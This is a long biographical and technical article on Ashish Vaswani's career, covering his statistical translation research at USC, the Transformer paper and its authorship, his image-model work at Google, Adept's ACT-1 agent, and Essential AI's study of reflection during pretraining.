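# Ashish Vaswani's career, from machine translation at USC to the Transformer, Essential AI and Nvidia

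## Machine translation and neural language models at USC, 2004 to 2016

Ashish Vaswani is a computer scientist at Nvidia, the maker of AI chips. He is best known for the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. He is listed first among its eight authors. Before the paper, he spent about twelve years at the University of Southern California (USC), working mostly on machine translation.

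### How a statistical translation system worked

When Vaswani began his doctorate in 2004, the leading research approach to automatic translation was statistical machine translation. This method used probabilities estimated from large collections of already translated text, such as the multilingual records of the European Parliament.

Building a system began with word alignment. A program matched words between paired sentences, such as a French sentence and its English translation. Another program then extracted translation rules from the aligned sentences. These rules were pairs of matching phrases, some with gaps for other phrases to fill. To translate a new sentence, a search program called the decoder tried many combinations of rules and scored each result. Part of the score came from the rules, and another part came from a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next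 word given the words before it. The language model was included to give a higher score to fluent English, such as "strong tea" rather than "powerful tea", and it did this without using the French sentence.

The usual language models of the time were based on counts of word sequences. A 5-gram model, for example, estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the same four words in a large body of text. But most five-word strings are rare or absent even in hundreds of millions of words of text. The counts also don't record which words are similar, so having counted "the cat sat on the" does not help the model estimate the probability of "the dog sat on the".

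A neural network can get around this. It turns some numbers into others through a chain of simple arithmetic steps, and its output depends on numbers inside it called weights. Training runs the network on many examples, adjusting the weights slightly each time to move the output closer to the right answer.

Researchers measured progress with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. BLEU rewards words and short phrases that the two share, so a good translation in different words can score badly. The systems in this section scored between about 17 and 45, and most of their improvements were a point or less.

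### From Mesra to the Information Sciences Institute

Vaswani earned his first degree, in computer science, from the Birla Institute of Technology in Mesra, India, in 2002. He then interned at IBM and Google before starting at USC in 2004, according to *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT*, a profile from the university's engineering school (Dawson, 2023). His doctoral advisers were David Chiang and Liang Huang, and he worked in Kevin Knight's natural language processing group at USC's Information Sciences Institute.

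Vaswani's earliest papers listed in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Ashish Vaswani*) date from 2006 and 2007 and are about dialogue systems rather than translation. One system was for military training, and the other was a "virtual human" for practising tactical questioning. Chiang joined the institute in 2006, according to his CV at the University of Notre Dame, and his first joint papers with Vaswani date from 2010. By then Chiang had devised a well-known translation system whose rules could contain gaps, and both of the translation papers described next used it. In 2012 Vaswani also went to Papua New Guinea for a project that applied language technology to documenting endangered languages.

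### Removing spurious word pairs

In 2012, most translation systems still took their word alignments from the IBM models, a family of statistical models about twenty years old. These models contain a large table of translation probabilities. Each entry, t(f | e), is the probability that the English word e produces the foreign word f. The training data doesn't mark which words correspond, so the program starts from rough probabilities, uses them to guess the alignments, re-estimates the probabilities from the guesses, and repeats. Each round makes the observed translations more probable under the model.

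That aim has a bad side effect with rare words. If an English word occurs only once in the whole collection, its probabilities depend on a single sentence pair, so the training procedure can assign them to whatever foreign words in that pair are otherwise hard to explain. Researchers call these rare words "garbage collectors". Their false links block the extraction of good translation rules.

Vaswani, Huang and Chiang (2012), in *Smaller Alignment Models for Better Translations*, proposed charging the model for every word pair it keeps. The natural charge is the l0-norm, which is simply a count of the nonzero entries in the table. But a count jumps from 0 to 1 the moment an entry leaves zero, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They therefore used a smooth approximation, in which each entry costs

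1 − exp(−t(f | e) / β)

where β is a small number that sets how closely the curve follows the true count. Take β = 0.05, one of the values they tried. An entry of zero costs nothing and an entry of 0.5 costs almost exactly 1. If an English word spreads its probability evenly over ten foreign words, the ten entries of 0.1 together cost about 8.6. If it puts everything on one foreign word, the cost is 1. A further setting, α, fixes how heavily the charge counts against the fit to the data. A word pair survives only if it explains enough of the text to pay for its place.

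Vaswani, Chiang and Adam Pauls had already used the same penalty in 2010 to label words by part of speech, but their general-purpose optimiser could not handle a table as large as word alignment needs. The 2012 paper replaced it with a simpler method, which adjusts the probabilities to reduce the objective function and then moves them to the nearest set that sums to one.

The table shows the gains over the ordinary IBM models. F1 measures agreement with hand-made alignments on a scale of 0 to 100. Where there are two BLEU figures, they are for test sets from different years.

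| Into English from | Alignment F1 | Distinct word translations in the table | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +3.3 | −43% | +0.8 |
| Arabic (smaller collection) | +5.9 | −39% | +1.3, +1.2 |
| Arabic (larger collection) | +5.6 | −47% | +0.9, +0.4 |
| Urdu | no hand alignments | −29% | +0.6, +1.4 |
| Czech | +6.7 | −33% | +0.6, +0.4 |

All the BLEU gains were statistically significant, and garbage collecting decreased. In the smaller Arabic collection, words that occurred only once linked to 1.8 words on average with the penalty, down from 4.5 without it.

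The IBM models need no hand-made alignments, but Vaswani and colleagues used a few hundred hand-aligned sentences to choose α and β for Arabic, Chinese and Czech. This is a limited drawback, since almost every setting they tried on Arabic beat the ordinary models, and Urdu improved with settings they had picked without hand-aligned data. Better alignments did not bring proportionally better translations. Czech had the largest gain in F1 but one of the smallest in BLEU, and in one Arabic test, the alignments that ranked second by F1 produced translations half a BLEU point better than the top-ranked ones did. The team released the method as an add-on to GIZA++, the free alignment toolkit that most groups already used.

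### A neural language model inside the decoder

In his next translation paper, Vaswani turned from alignment to fluency. Neural language models had existed for a decade, and Holger Schwenk had shown large gains from them in translation by 2007, but few groups adopted them. In his textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn attributes this mainly to the amount of computation they required. He adds that many groups lacked graphics processing units (GPUs), chips suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, or the experience to use them.

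Vaswani's advisers remember him as an early believer in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Chiang told Dawson that Vaswani was "one of the very first people" to see its potential for language processing "back in 2011". Huang recalled him building a GPU workstation from scratch in his office when few in the field saw the point of one, and called the Transformer paper "kind of a 'reward'" for that early belief. Both men were speaking in 2023, nearly six years after the Transformer and a few months after ChatGPT had made it famous, to a university publication that was celebrating the connection. Hindsight may have sharpened their memories, but they fit the publication record, where the first paper with a neural network in its title appears in 2013.

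That paper is Vaswani, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding with Large-Scale Neural Language Models Improves Translation*. The other authors were Yinggong Zhao, a visitor from Nanjing University, Victoria Fossum and Chiang. (Dawson's profile links the paper to Knight, who led the group but is not among its authors.)

Their network, which follows a 2003 design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, predicts a word from the four words before it. It first replaces each of these words with a vector of 150 numbers learned in training. Words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors, so what the network learns from sentences about cats carries over to sentences about dogs. The network then multiplies each vector by a matrix of weights specific to the word's position, adds the four results, and sets any negative numbers to zero. This produces the first hidden layer, which has 750 numbers. Multiplying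 this layer by another matrix and again setting negatives to zero produces the second hidden layer, which has 150 numbers.

From those 150 numbers the network computes a positive score p(w | u) for every word w in its vocabulary, where u stands for the four preceding words. Scores are not yet probabilities, because they need not sum to one. To get a probability, the network has to divide by the total:

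P(w | u) = p(w | u) / Z(u), where Z(u) is the sum of the scores of all words in the vocabulary.

Most of the computation goes into scoring the vocabulary, which had 100,000 words in the paper's larger networks. Going by the layer sizes, each prediction takes about 560,000 multiplications in the two hidden layers and 15 million to score the whole vocabulary. Standard training does this for every position in the training text. For one of the networks, that text was 329 million words of news, and the team went through it ten times.

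Noise-contrastive estimation avoids the sum by setting the network an easier task, to tell real words from random ones. Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen had published the method in 2010, and Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh had applied it to a simpler kind of language model in 2012. For each training example the program takes the word that really came next and draws 100 noise words at random, with common words turning up more often. The network then has to classify each of the 101 words as real or noise. If q(w) is the frequency with which the program draws a word as noise, the probability that the word is real is

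p(w | u) / (p(w | u) + 100 · q(w)).

For instance, if the network gives a word a score of 0.02 and one noise word in 10,000 is that word, the probability that it is real is 0.02 / 0.03, or two thirds. Training raises this probability for real words and lowers it for noise words.

So each example requires scores for 101 words instead of 100,000, about a thousandth as many. The whole calculation shrinks by less, because the hidden layers need as many multiplications as before. By the same count, one prediction takes about 1/27 as many multiplications in total.

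Noise-contrastive training also avoids computing the total Z(u). Standard training cannot treat Z(u) as a free parameter, because the program would shrink it without limit to make the training text look more probable. Noise-contrastive training prevents this because inflated scores would make the noise words look real too. Vaswani and colleagues fixed Z(u) at one, and the network learned to produce scores that sum to roughly one without being normalized. The translation decoder could therefore use the raw scores and look up a five-word string in about 40 microseconds. In a timing test on 5.2 million words, standard training time grew roughly in line with vocabulary size, while noise-contrastive training time hardly changed.

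Speed mattered because Vaswani and his coauthors wanted to use the model inside the decoder, where it would have to be queried at every step of the search. Earlier work had mostly used neural language models for reranking, in which the model reorders a list of the decoder's best translations after the search is finished. Reranking cannot recover a good translation that the decoder has already discarded, but a model built into the decoder can guide the search itself.

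The built-in model raised BLEU on Chinese-English translation by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.6 points on the 2004, 2005 and 2006 test sets. The authors report gains of 0.2 to 0.4 from reranking, though their results table shows only 0.1 for 2005. Either way, the same network improved translation more when used during the search than when used afterward. The gains were smaller for European languages. The built-in model raised BLEU by 0.6 for French, 0.4 for German and 0.1 for Spanish. Reranking did slightly better for Spanish, which the authors thought might come from a mismatch between the tuning and test texts.

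These numbers are modest, and the improved systems still used two conventional language models alongside two neural ones. The scale was new. The authors knew of no earlier neural language model with so large a vocabulary that had been built directly into the decoder of a large translation system.

### After the thesis

Vaswani received his doctorate in 2014. The title of his thesis, *Smaller, Faster, and Accurate Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, fits both his 2012 paper on smaller alignment tables and his 2013 paper on a faster language model. Chiang left for Notre Dame the same year, while Vaswani stayed at the Information Sciences Institute and worked on a wider range of problems. He worked with Qing Dou and Knight on decipherment, which learns translations without using translated text, and with Leila Wehbe, Knight and Tom Mitchell on comparing language models with the brain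 activity of people reading. By 2016 he worked mainly on neural networks, which appear in the titles of four of the five papers that dblp lists for that year.

In *Simple, Fast Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Large RNN Vocabularies*, Zoph, Vaswani and colleagues (2016) extended noise-contrastive estimation to recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word and update a memory as they go, so a prediction can draw on more than the last four words. Barret Zoph, who had worked with Knight as an undergraduate, and Vaswani contributed equally. Jonathan May and Knight were the other authors.

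GPUs are fast when they can multiply one large block of numbers by another. The 2013 method used different noise words for each training example, which broke the work into small, differing pieces. The new paper's method drew one set of noise words and shared it among all the examples that the GPU processed together. Training ran at least four times faster than with separate noise words.

Zoph and colleagues tested their model on a standard collection of about 0.8 billion words, with a vocabulary of nearly 800,000. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty, was 43.2. Lower is better, and the best single model in the paper that introduced the test had scored 51.3 with about six times as many weights. The same year, Rafal Józefowicz, Noam Shazeer and three co-authors reached 30.0. They had independently thought of sharing noise words,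 and used 8,192 of them where Zoph and Vaswani used 100. Shazeer would soon co-author the Transformer paper with Vaswani.

In Arabic-English translation, a recurrent model trained this way added 1.4 and 1.1 BLEU on two test sets through reranking alone. These gains were well above those from reranking in 2013, but the languages and the underlying system were different, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the recurrent network.

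Vaswani also met Niki Parmar at USC. She would work with him on the Transformer and later co-found a company with him. She was a master's student in computer science doing research in Morteza Dehghani's Computational Social Science Lab, and he came to give a guest lecture on neural networks. According to Dawson, the two became friends and collaborators. Parmar joined Google right after graduating in 2015. Vaswani joined in 2016 as a research scientist at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group.

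## Google Brain and the Transformer, 2016 to 2021

When Vaswani joined Google Brain in 2016, neural networks had gone from being one part of a translation system to being the whole system. That year Google replaced the statistical system behind Google Translate with a pair of recurrent networks. The encoder turned the source sentence into a series of vectors, and the decoder wrote the translation one word at a time. Before each new word, the decoder took a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, with more weight on the source words most relevant to the next word. Researchers call this weighting attention. The Transformer kept the encoder, decoder and attention but dropped the recurrence.

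### What recurrent networks did badly

A recurrent network updates its internal state one word at a time, so it cannot start on the twentieth word of a sentence until it has processed the first nineteen. These small steps leave much of a GPU's capacity idle. Programmers could process many sentences in parallel, but the chip's memory limited how many. Noam Shazeer said in *AI Transformed*, an undated interview in The Batch, that a chip multiplying a single vector by a matrix of weights spends 99 percent of the time reading the matrix from memory.

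Linking distant words was a different problem. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a post on Google's research blog, gives the example of a sentence that begins "I arrived at the bank after crossing the" and ends in either "road" or "river". A recurrent network can connect "bank" with "river" only by carrying information through every word in between, and the more steps a connection takes, the harder it is to learn. Convolutional networks, which combine each word with its near neighbours, can process all the words at once. But they need a stack of layers to link distant words, and the number of steps still grows with the distance.

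Vaswani has described his goal as broader than translation. He told Dawson in 2023 that he had been "seeking a universal model" that would bring all kinds of data together "just like the human brain". He said this after six years of success, but there is also evidence from the time. In June 2017, the month the Transformer paper appeared, most of its authors, including Vaswani, also released *One Model To Learn Them All*. *One Model* trained a single network, of a different design, on eight tasks covering speech, images and text, and its introduction makes the same comparison with the brain.

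### Self-attention, step by step

Self-attention recomputes each word's vector as a weighted mix of vectors from the same text. In the sentence about the river, a large weight on "river" would move the vector for "bank" toward the riverside meaning.

The network multiplies each word's vector by three matrices of weights to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a word, it computes the dot product of that word's query with the key of every word in the text, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. These dot products determine how much of each word's value goes into the updated vector.

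Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, stacked the queries, keys and values of the whole text into three matrices, Q, K and V, and wrote the calculation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and d_k is the number of components in each key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total.

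Suppose a text has three words, d_k = 4, and the first word's query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three keys. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or about 14.2.

Without the division, the first word would get a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.67. The effect is worse with longer vectors, because their dot products tend to be larger. The paper used keys of 64 numbers. If each number in the vectors varied by about 1, random dot products would typically be around 8 in size. Softmax would then give almost all the weight to one word, and small changes to the network's weights would hardly alter the output, so training would have little information about how to adjust them. Dividing by √64, which is 8, brings the scores back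 to around 1.

In this calculation, the result for one word doesn't depend on the result for another, so a GPU can process the whole text at once. Any two words are also a single step apart. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. By the paper's formulas, a self-attention layer needs on the order of n² · d operations and a recurrent layer n · d², where n is the number of words and d the length of their vectors. With d = 512, self-attention takes about a tenth as many operations for a text of 50 words, but about twenty times as many for one of 10,000. Translation systems worked on single sentences, so this hardly mattered in 2017.

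### Heads, positions, encoder and decoder

Interpreting a verb, for example, may require information from both its subject and a distant object, but a single weighted average blurs the two together. The Transformer therefore runs eight self-attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices and vectors of 64 numbers. It then joins the eight results and multiplies them by another matrix. In the paper's tests, a model with one head scored 0.9 BLEU lower than the best setting, and 32 heads were also worse than eight.

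Self-attention alone does not account for word order, so it would give "dog" the same new vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The Transformer therefore starts by adding a second vector to each word's vector, made of sines and cosines of the word's position. These waves repeat at intervals from about 6 to about 63,000 positions. In tests, position vectors learned during training worked almost equally well.

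The encoder has six layers. Each applies self-attention and then passes every word's vector separately through a small two-step network. The decoder has six similar layers, but their self-attention gives no weight to later words, since the model must predict them. Each decoder layer also has a second attention step, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder, so that the translation can draw on the source sentence.

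During training the correct translation is available, so the decoder can predict all its words at once. When translating new text, it still produces them one at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, which requires summing over the whole vocabulary, a step that Vaswani's language models at USC had avoided. For German the vocabulary had about 37,000 entries, many of them pieces of words, compared with 100,000 in his larger networks of 2013.

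### Results in 2017

The paper tested two sizes of Transformer on standard collections of 4.5 million English-German and 36 million English-French sentence pairs. The table compares them with the best earlier systems, including ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. The training figures are the authors' estimates, in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| System | English-German BLEU | English-French BLEU | Training, German | Training, French |
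|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| Best earlier single network | 26.0 | 40.6 | 20 | 120 |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The German result was the clearest. The big model beat the previous best by just over 2 points, a large step beside the gains of a point or less in Vaswani's earlier papers. Even the base model, which trained for 12 hours, beat every earlier system. On French, however, the base model scored below all the systems in the comparison. The big model reached 41.8 after 3.5 days on eight GPUs, with about a fiftieth of the computation of the best ensemble. (The paper's abstract and results table give 41.8, but its text gives 41.0 for the same model. The lower figure would still beat the best single network, though not the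 best ensemble.)

"Attention Is All You Need" also tested the Transformer on parsing, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. With little adjustment and a lot of extra training data, a four-layer Transformer scored 92.7 out of 100, third among the systems listed in the paper. This suggested that the design could do more than translate, though still only with text.

### Who did what

Vaswani's name comes first on the Transformer paper, but a note on its first page reads "Equal contribution. Listing order is random." and then describes what each author did. Press accounts often call him the paper's "lead author", as does *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023), a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives. The mistake is natural, because the first name on a computer science paper usually belongs to the person who did most of the work.

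| Author | Contribution according to the note |
|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea |
| Ashish Vaswani | Designed and built the first Transformer models with Polosukhin; "crucially involved in every aspect of this work" |
| Illia Polosukhin | Designed and built the first models with Vaswani |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed the scaled dot product, multiple heads and the position vectors; involved in nearly every detail |
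| Niki Parmar | Designed, built, tuned and tested countless versions of the model |
| Llion Jones | Tried further versions; responsible for the first codebase, efficient use of the trained model and visualizations |
| Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez | Designed and built much of tensor2tensor, the code library that replaced the first codebase and greatly improved the results |

The original idea was Uszkoreit's, and the formula in the worked example came from Shazeer, but Vaswani's part was still unusually large. He helped turn the idea into a working model, and only he and Shazeer get credit for work on nearly every part of the project. It is accurate to call him the first-listed author, and it would also be fair to call him a central author.

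The participants' later recollections mostly fit the note. According to Advisor Perspectives, Uszkoreit, Vaswani and Polosukhin discussed using attention for translation over lunch at Google. Polosukhin was about to leave the company. In *The AI Pioneer Developing New Kinds of Medicine* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?, Uszkoreit recalled that Polosukhin had "nothing to lose" and that this attitude encouraged others who joined early. Shazeer told The Batch that he overheard colleagues in a hallway talking about replacing recurrent networks with attention, and joined in.

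Accounts differ on who built the first Transformer and when. NBC Chicago reported in 2024 that Polosukhin went back to his desk after a lunch and built what may have been the first one. The report did not mention Vaswani. The note is better evidence that Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first models together, because all eight authors signed it at the time. The Bloomberg column puts the lunch in 2017, about five months before the paper, but according to Dawson, Vaswani started work on the model in 2016.

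At a March 2024 conference panel, which Nvidia hosted and wrote up, Jones recalled that the team began removing parts of the model to measure the damage and was surprised to find that the results improved. Gomez, then an intern, spent the night before the deadline at Google with Vaswani. He told Merritt, for the 2022 explainer *What Is a Transformer Model?*, that Vaswani was already convinced the work would be "a huge deal", while Gomez, by his own admission, wrongly expected only a modest gain on a benchmark.

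### How much came from the architecture?

The 2017 paper combined self-attention with newer training techniques that the older systems in its comparison mostly lacked. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Chen, Firat and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two. Vaswani and five others from the Transformer team were among the paper's 16 authors, but the three lead researchers were not from that team.

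They rearranged the layers of Google's recurrent system and added multiple attention heads, label smoothing and layer normalization from the newer designs. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less certain of each word, and layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. They then trained the revised system and the Transformer on the same data and scored both the same way.

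| System | English-French BLEU | English-German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent system | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 |
| Improved recurrent system | 41.00 | 28.49 |
| Best hybrid for each language | 41.67 | 28.84 |

The improved recurrent system slightly outscored the Transformer in both languages, so self-attention was not necessary for translation of this quality. But some of the borrowed techniques were part of the Transformer. Without multiple heads, the recurrent system's score on French fell to 40.44, below that of the complete Transformer.

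The Transformer also remained more efficient to train. Both systems took 120 hours to train on French, but the recurrent one used 32 GPUs and the Transformer 16. On German, the recurrent system finished sooner but needed about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours.

Self-attention worked best in the encoder. A Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 BLEU on French, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. Google Translate adopted the first combination in 2020. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, which began in 2018, instead use a Transformer decoder with no encoder. These models train on far more text than any translation system of the time, so needing less compute to train probably mattered more than a fraction of a BLEU point.

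### From words to images

Vaswani spent much of his remaining time at Google applying self-attention to images. The main obstacle was the length of the sequences. An image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, becomes a sequence of 3,072 numbers, and comparing each with every other takes more than nine million dot products.

*Image Transformer* (Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) solved this by limiting self-attention to a neighbourhood around each pixel, as the 2017 paper had suggested for long inputs. The model generates a picture by predicting one pixel after another, much as a language model predicts words. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it lowered the best published prediction error from 3.83 to 3.77, a gain of less than 2 percent. Its results were more striking when it enlarged very small pictures, fooling human judges three times more often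 than the previous best system.

Image recognition was harder to improve with self-attention, because convolutional networks already did it very well. Bello, Zoph, Vaswani and colleagues (2019) added self-attention to these networks in *Attention Augmented Convolutional Networks*. Zoph had collaborated with Vaswani at USC. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.3 percentage points over ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Self-attention alone was competitive, but the combination did best.

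A second paper from 2019, by Prajit Ramachandran, Parmar, Vaswani and three others, used local self-attention instead of the convolutions that combine neighbouring pixels in the main blocks of a ResNet. According to *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021), the modified network outperformed the original. Vaswani was the first-listed author of the follow-up, *Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* (2021). Its version of ResNet-50 needed 18.0 million weights instead of 25.5 million. Vaswani left Google that year to start the company Adept.

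By then another Google team, which included Uszkoreit, had taken a simpler route. Their 2020 Vision Transformer cut each picture into patches and fed these to a nearly unchanged Transformer as if they were words. *A Survey of Visual Transformers* reports that it matched or beat the leading convolutional networks after pretraining on a private collection of about 300 million images. This supported Vaswani's belief that one design could serve for different kinds of data, but the model relied on more data rather than the specialized local attention he had worked on. His own image models were still separate networks for separate tasks. Of his Google papers described here, only *One Model To Learn Them All* trained a single network on speech, images and text together.

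### The Transformer in 2026

In 2026 the Transformer is still the basis of most large language models, and the 2017 paper has more than 150,000 citations. Biologists also use the Transformer in AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which treats chains of amino acids somewhat like text.

Several of the authors have said they would like to see something better than the Transformer. Gomez complained at the 2024 panel that current models were too similar to those of six or seven years before. He also told VentureBeat (*Attention is all you need creators look beyond Transformers at Nvidia GTC*) that very long texts become too expensive. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, which mattered little for single sentences. Jones thought that better designs probably existed already, but that the industry would switch only to one that was "clearly, obviously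 better".

Some of the proposed replacements bring recurrence back. TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman* (2025) describes one from Manifest AI that trains in parallel like a Transformer but needs computation that grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Its developers promise that it will train more than ten times faster.

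## Adept and the first years of Essential AI, 2021 to spring 2025

Vaswani left Google in 2021 to start Adept, which aimed to build Transformers that could operate software. Niki Parmar also left Google to co-found it. She said she left because Google set up its AI research to improve existing products rather than to create new categories of product, while at Adept "we can have both research and product together" (Kahn, 2022, *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*).

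Kahn quotes Vaswani only on his hope of building machines that "perform actions for people, not just have conversations with them". Adept's launch announcement gives a similar account. At Google, Vaswani, Parmar and their colleague David Luan had trained larger and larger Transformers, hoping for one model that could serve every purpose, but found that such models could write well and could not act. Their hope for a single model fits the "universal model" that Vaswani has described as his goal.

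### Adept and ACT-1

Sources disagree on whether Adept began in 2021 or 2022. Fortune (2024) and the podcast Latent Space both give 2022. But when Adept announced itself on 26 April 2022, it said it was coming out of "stealth" (working without publicity), and it had already raised $65 million. The founders had probably begun work in 2021, the year Vaswani left Google.

Luan, who had led Google's large model program and, before that, engineering at OpenAI, was chief executive. Vaswani was chief scientist and Parmar chief technology officer. AWSInsider (2024) names four other co-founders: Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot.

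Adept planned to train one model to use any program, from Photoshop to the database tool Airtable, when asked in ordinary English. In July 2022, Kahn described an early demonstration that worked with a database. A user asked for the name and population of every country, then for a bar chart, then for only the six largest countries. When the user complained that the horizontal axis was hard to read, the software tilted the labels. Vaswani wanted it eventually to take a vague request, such as one for a report on how a company's customers were "churning", or leaving, and produce the whole report without further instructions.

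Adept published its main demonstration, *ACT-1*, on 14 September 2022. ACT-1, short for Action Transformer, worked through a Chrome extension. It received the visible part of a web page in a custom format that Adept had designed to work across websites. It could click, type and scroll, using the page's buttons, text boxes and other elements. After each action it received the updated page and chose the next action, until it had finished the task.

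Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022) describes a video in which a user asks for a house in Houston for a family of four with a budget of $600,000, and ACT-1 changes the settings on the property site Redfin until a match appears. In another video, a single sentence replaces ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. Other videos show ACT-1 working in a spreadsheet, combining several programs, looking up facts online and correcting a mistake after one piece of feedback.

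These videos are evidence that a Transformer could complete multi-step tasks on real websites, but they don't show how often it failed. Adept chose the examples and sped up the recordings. Its announcement gave no success rate, model size or description of the training data, and left the technical details for a later post. At that point, ACT-1 worked only in the browser. Adept signed the announcement as a team, so Vaswani's own contribution to ACT-1 is unclear.

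Vaswani and Parmar left Adept a few months later, in late 2022. Fortune reported that they went to start their own company but gave no reason for the break. A profile on the website Prometheus Root attributes it to "disagreements with investors" but cites no source, so it is weak evidence. A quarrel over the basic product seems unlikely, because Fortune described their next company as pursuing a similar idea.

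Adept raised another $350 million in March 2023, but according to Fortune it struggled to win major customers. In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and the four other remaining co-founders and licensed Adept's technology, Bloomberg reported in *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). About 20 employees remained at Adept, according to GeekWire.

### Essential AI and the "Enterprise Brain"

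The new company was Essential AI, with Vaswani as chief executive. In May 2023, Tong and Hu reported for Reuters, in *Top ex-Google AI researchers raise funding from Thrive Capital*, that the company had raised $8 million in an investment led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm. Essential AI was still in stealth and had no product.

Essential AI announced itself publicly on 12 December 2023, with a further $56.5 million in funding. March Capital led the round, joined by Google, Nvidia, AMD, Franklin Venture Partners, KB Investment and Thrive. Essential AI said it had previously raised $8.3 million, which brought the total to nearly $65 million. Google was investing in two researchers who had left the company, and Nvidia later hired the team.

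Essential AI first planned to make business software. According to Bloomberg Law's *Essential AI Comes Out of Stealth With $57 Million in Funding* (2023), the company intended to use AI for corporate work such as data analysis and to automate monotonous tasks. Vaswani said such work was "harder than it should be". The company called its technology the "Enterprise Brain".

Parmar had left by February 2025. That month Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had "recently hired" her, while Vaswani was still running Essential AI. They gave no exact date and no reason. Her name is also missing from the contributor lists of the two papers that Essential AI published that spring. (Both lists include a Mohit Parmar, who is a different person.)

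### Planted errors and self-correction

The two papers were about pretraining and had little to do with office tasks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They usually then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers.

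In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reflection, in which a model checks and revises its reasoning, emerged during reinforcement learning. Vaswani and his colleagues tested whether it begins earlier, during pre-training, in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (April 2025). They gave models a question and reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the models continue. A model passed if it still reached the right answer.

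To plant errors in correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the team used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which turned each solution into a short computer program, introduced an error and translated the result back into prose. For example, if Sam has 8 apples and buys 5 more, a correct solution starts with 8 and reaches 13, while a faulty one might start with "8 × 2 = 16 apples" and reach 21. The team used seven kinds of error, such as changing the starting number, altering the last calculation or leaving out a step, and discarded cases where the final answer stayed the same. From 1,319 problems they obtained 9,070 faulty solutions.

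They made similar tests for logic, computer code and general knowledge, six sets in all. The team tested 40 copies of OLMo-2 models, which the Allen Institute for AI had saved at many points during pretraining and released. The models had 7, 13 or 32 billion weights.

Even the least trained copy, which had processed 38 billion tokens, or about 1 percent of the pretraining text for a model of its size, corrected at least one planted error in five of the six test sets. According to the paper's summary, reflection across several subjects appeared at 198 billion tokens, or about 5 percent. Of the 240 combinations of copy and test set, 231 produced at least one correction.

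One correction among hundreds or thousands of questions is an easy standard to meet, however, and the team counted every right answer as reflection, even if the model's response never mentioned a mistake. A lucky guess would count, as would a trivia answer the model already knew. The trend is stronger evidence. Accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining computation, with an average correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. Explicit mentions of the errors also became more common as pretraining went on. The team counted these with an automatic classifier. When they checked it against human judgments, at least 95 percent of the cases it flagged were real, but it missed between 25 and 40 percent of the real ones.

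The word "Wait," is itself a hint that something is wrong, so the team also tried leaving it out and replacing it with "Wait, I made a mistake". Models corrected some errors with no hint at all, and more as pretraining advanced. Their accuracy with "Wait," alone closely followed the formula

accuracy = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Here e is the share of cases in which the model explicitly reflected, a is its accuracy when told there was a mistake, and b is its accuracy from silent corrections with no hint. If e were 0.5, a 0.6 and b 0.2, the formula would give 0.4. So "Wait," seems to work by prompting the model to look for an error, and when the model looks, it performs about as well as if it had been told the error was there.

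Models were worse at correcting their own mistakes. They made at least one correction in 154 of 240 cases, and the correlation between accuracy and pretraining averaged only about 0.36. These questions were harder because the team deliberately kept only those that every tested copy of the same size had got wrong. Some sets were also small, with as few as 41 questions.

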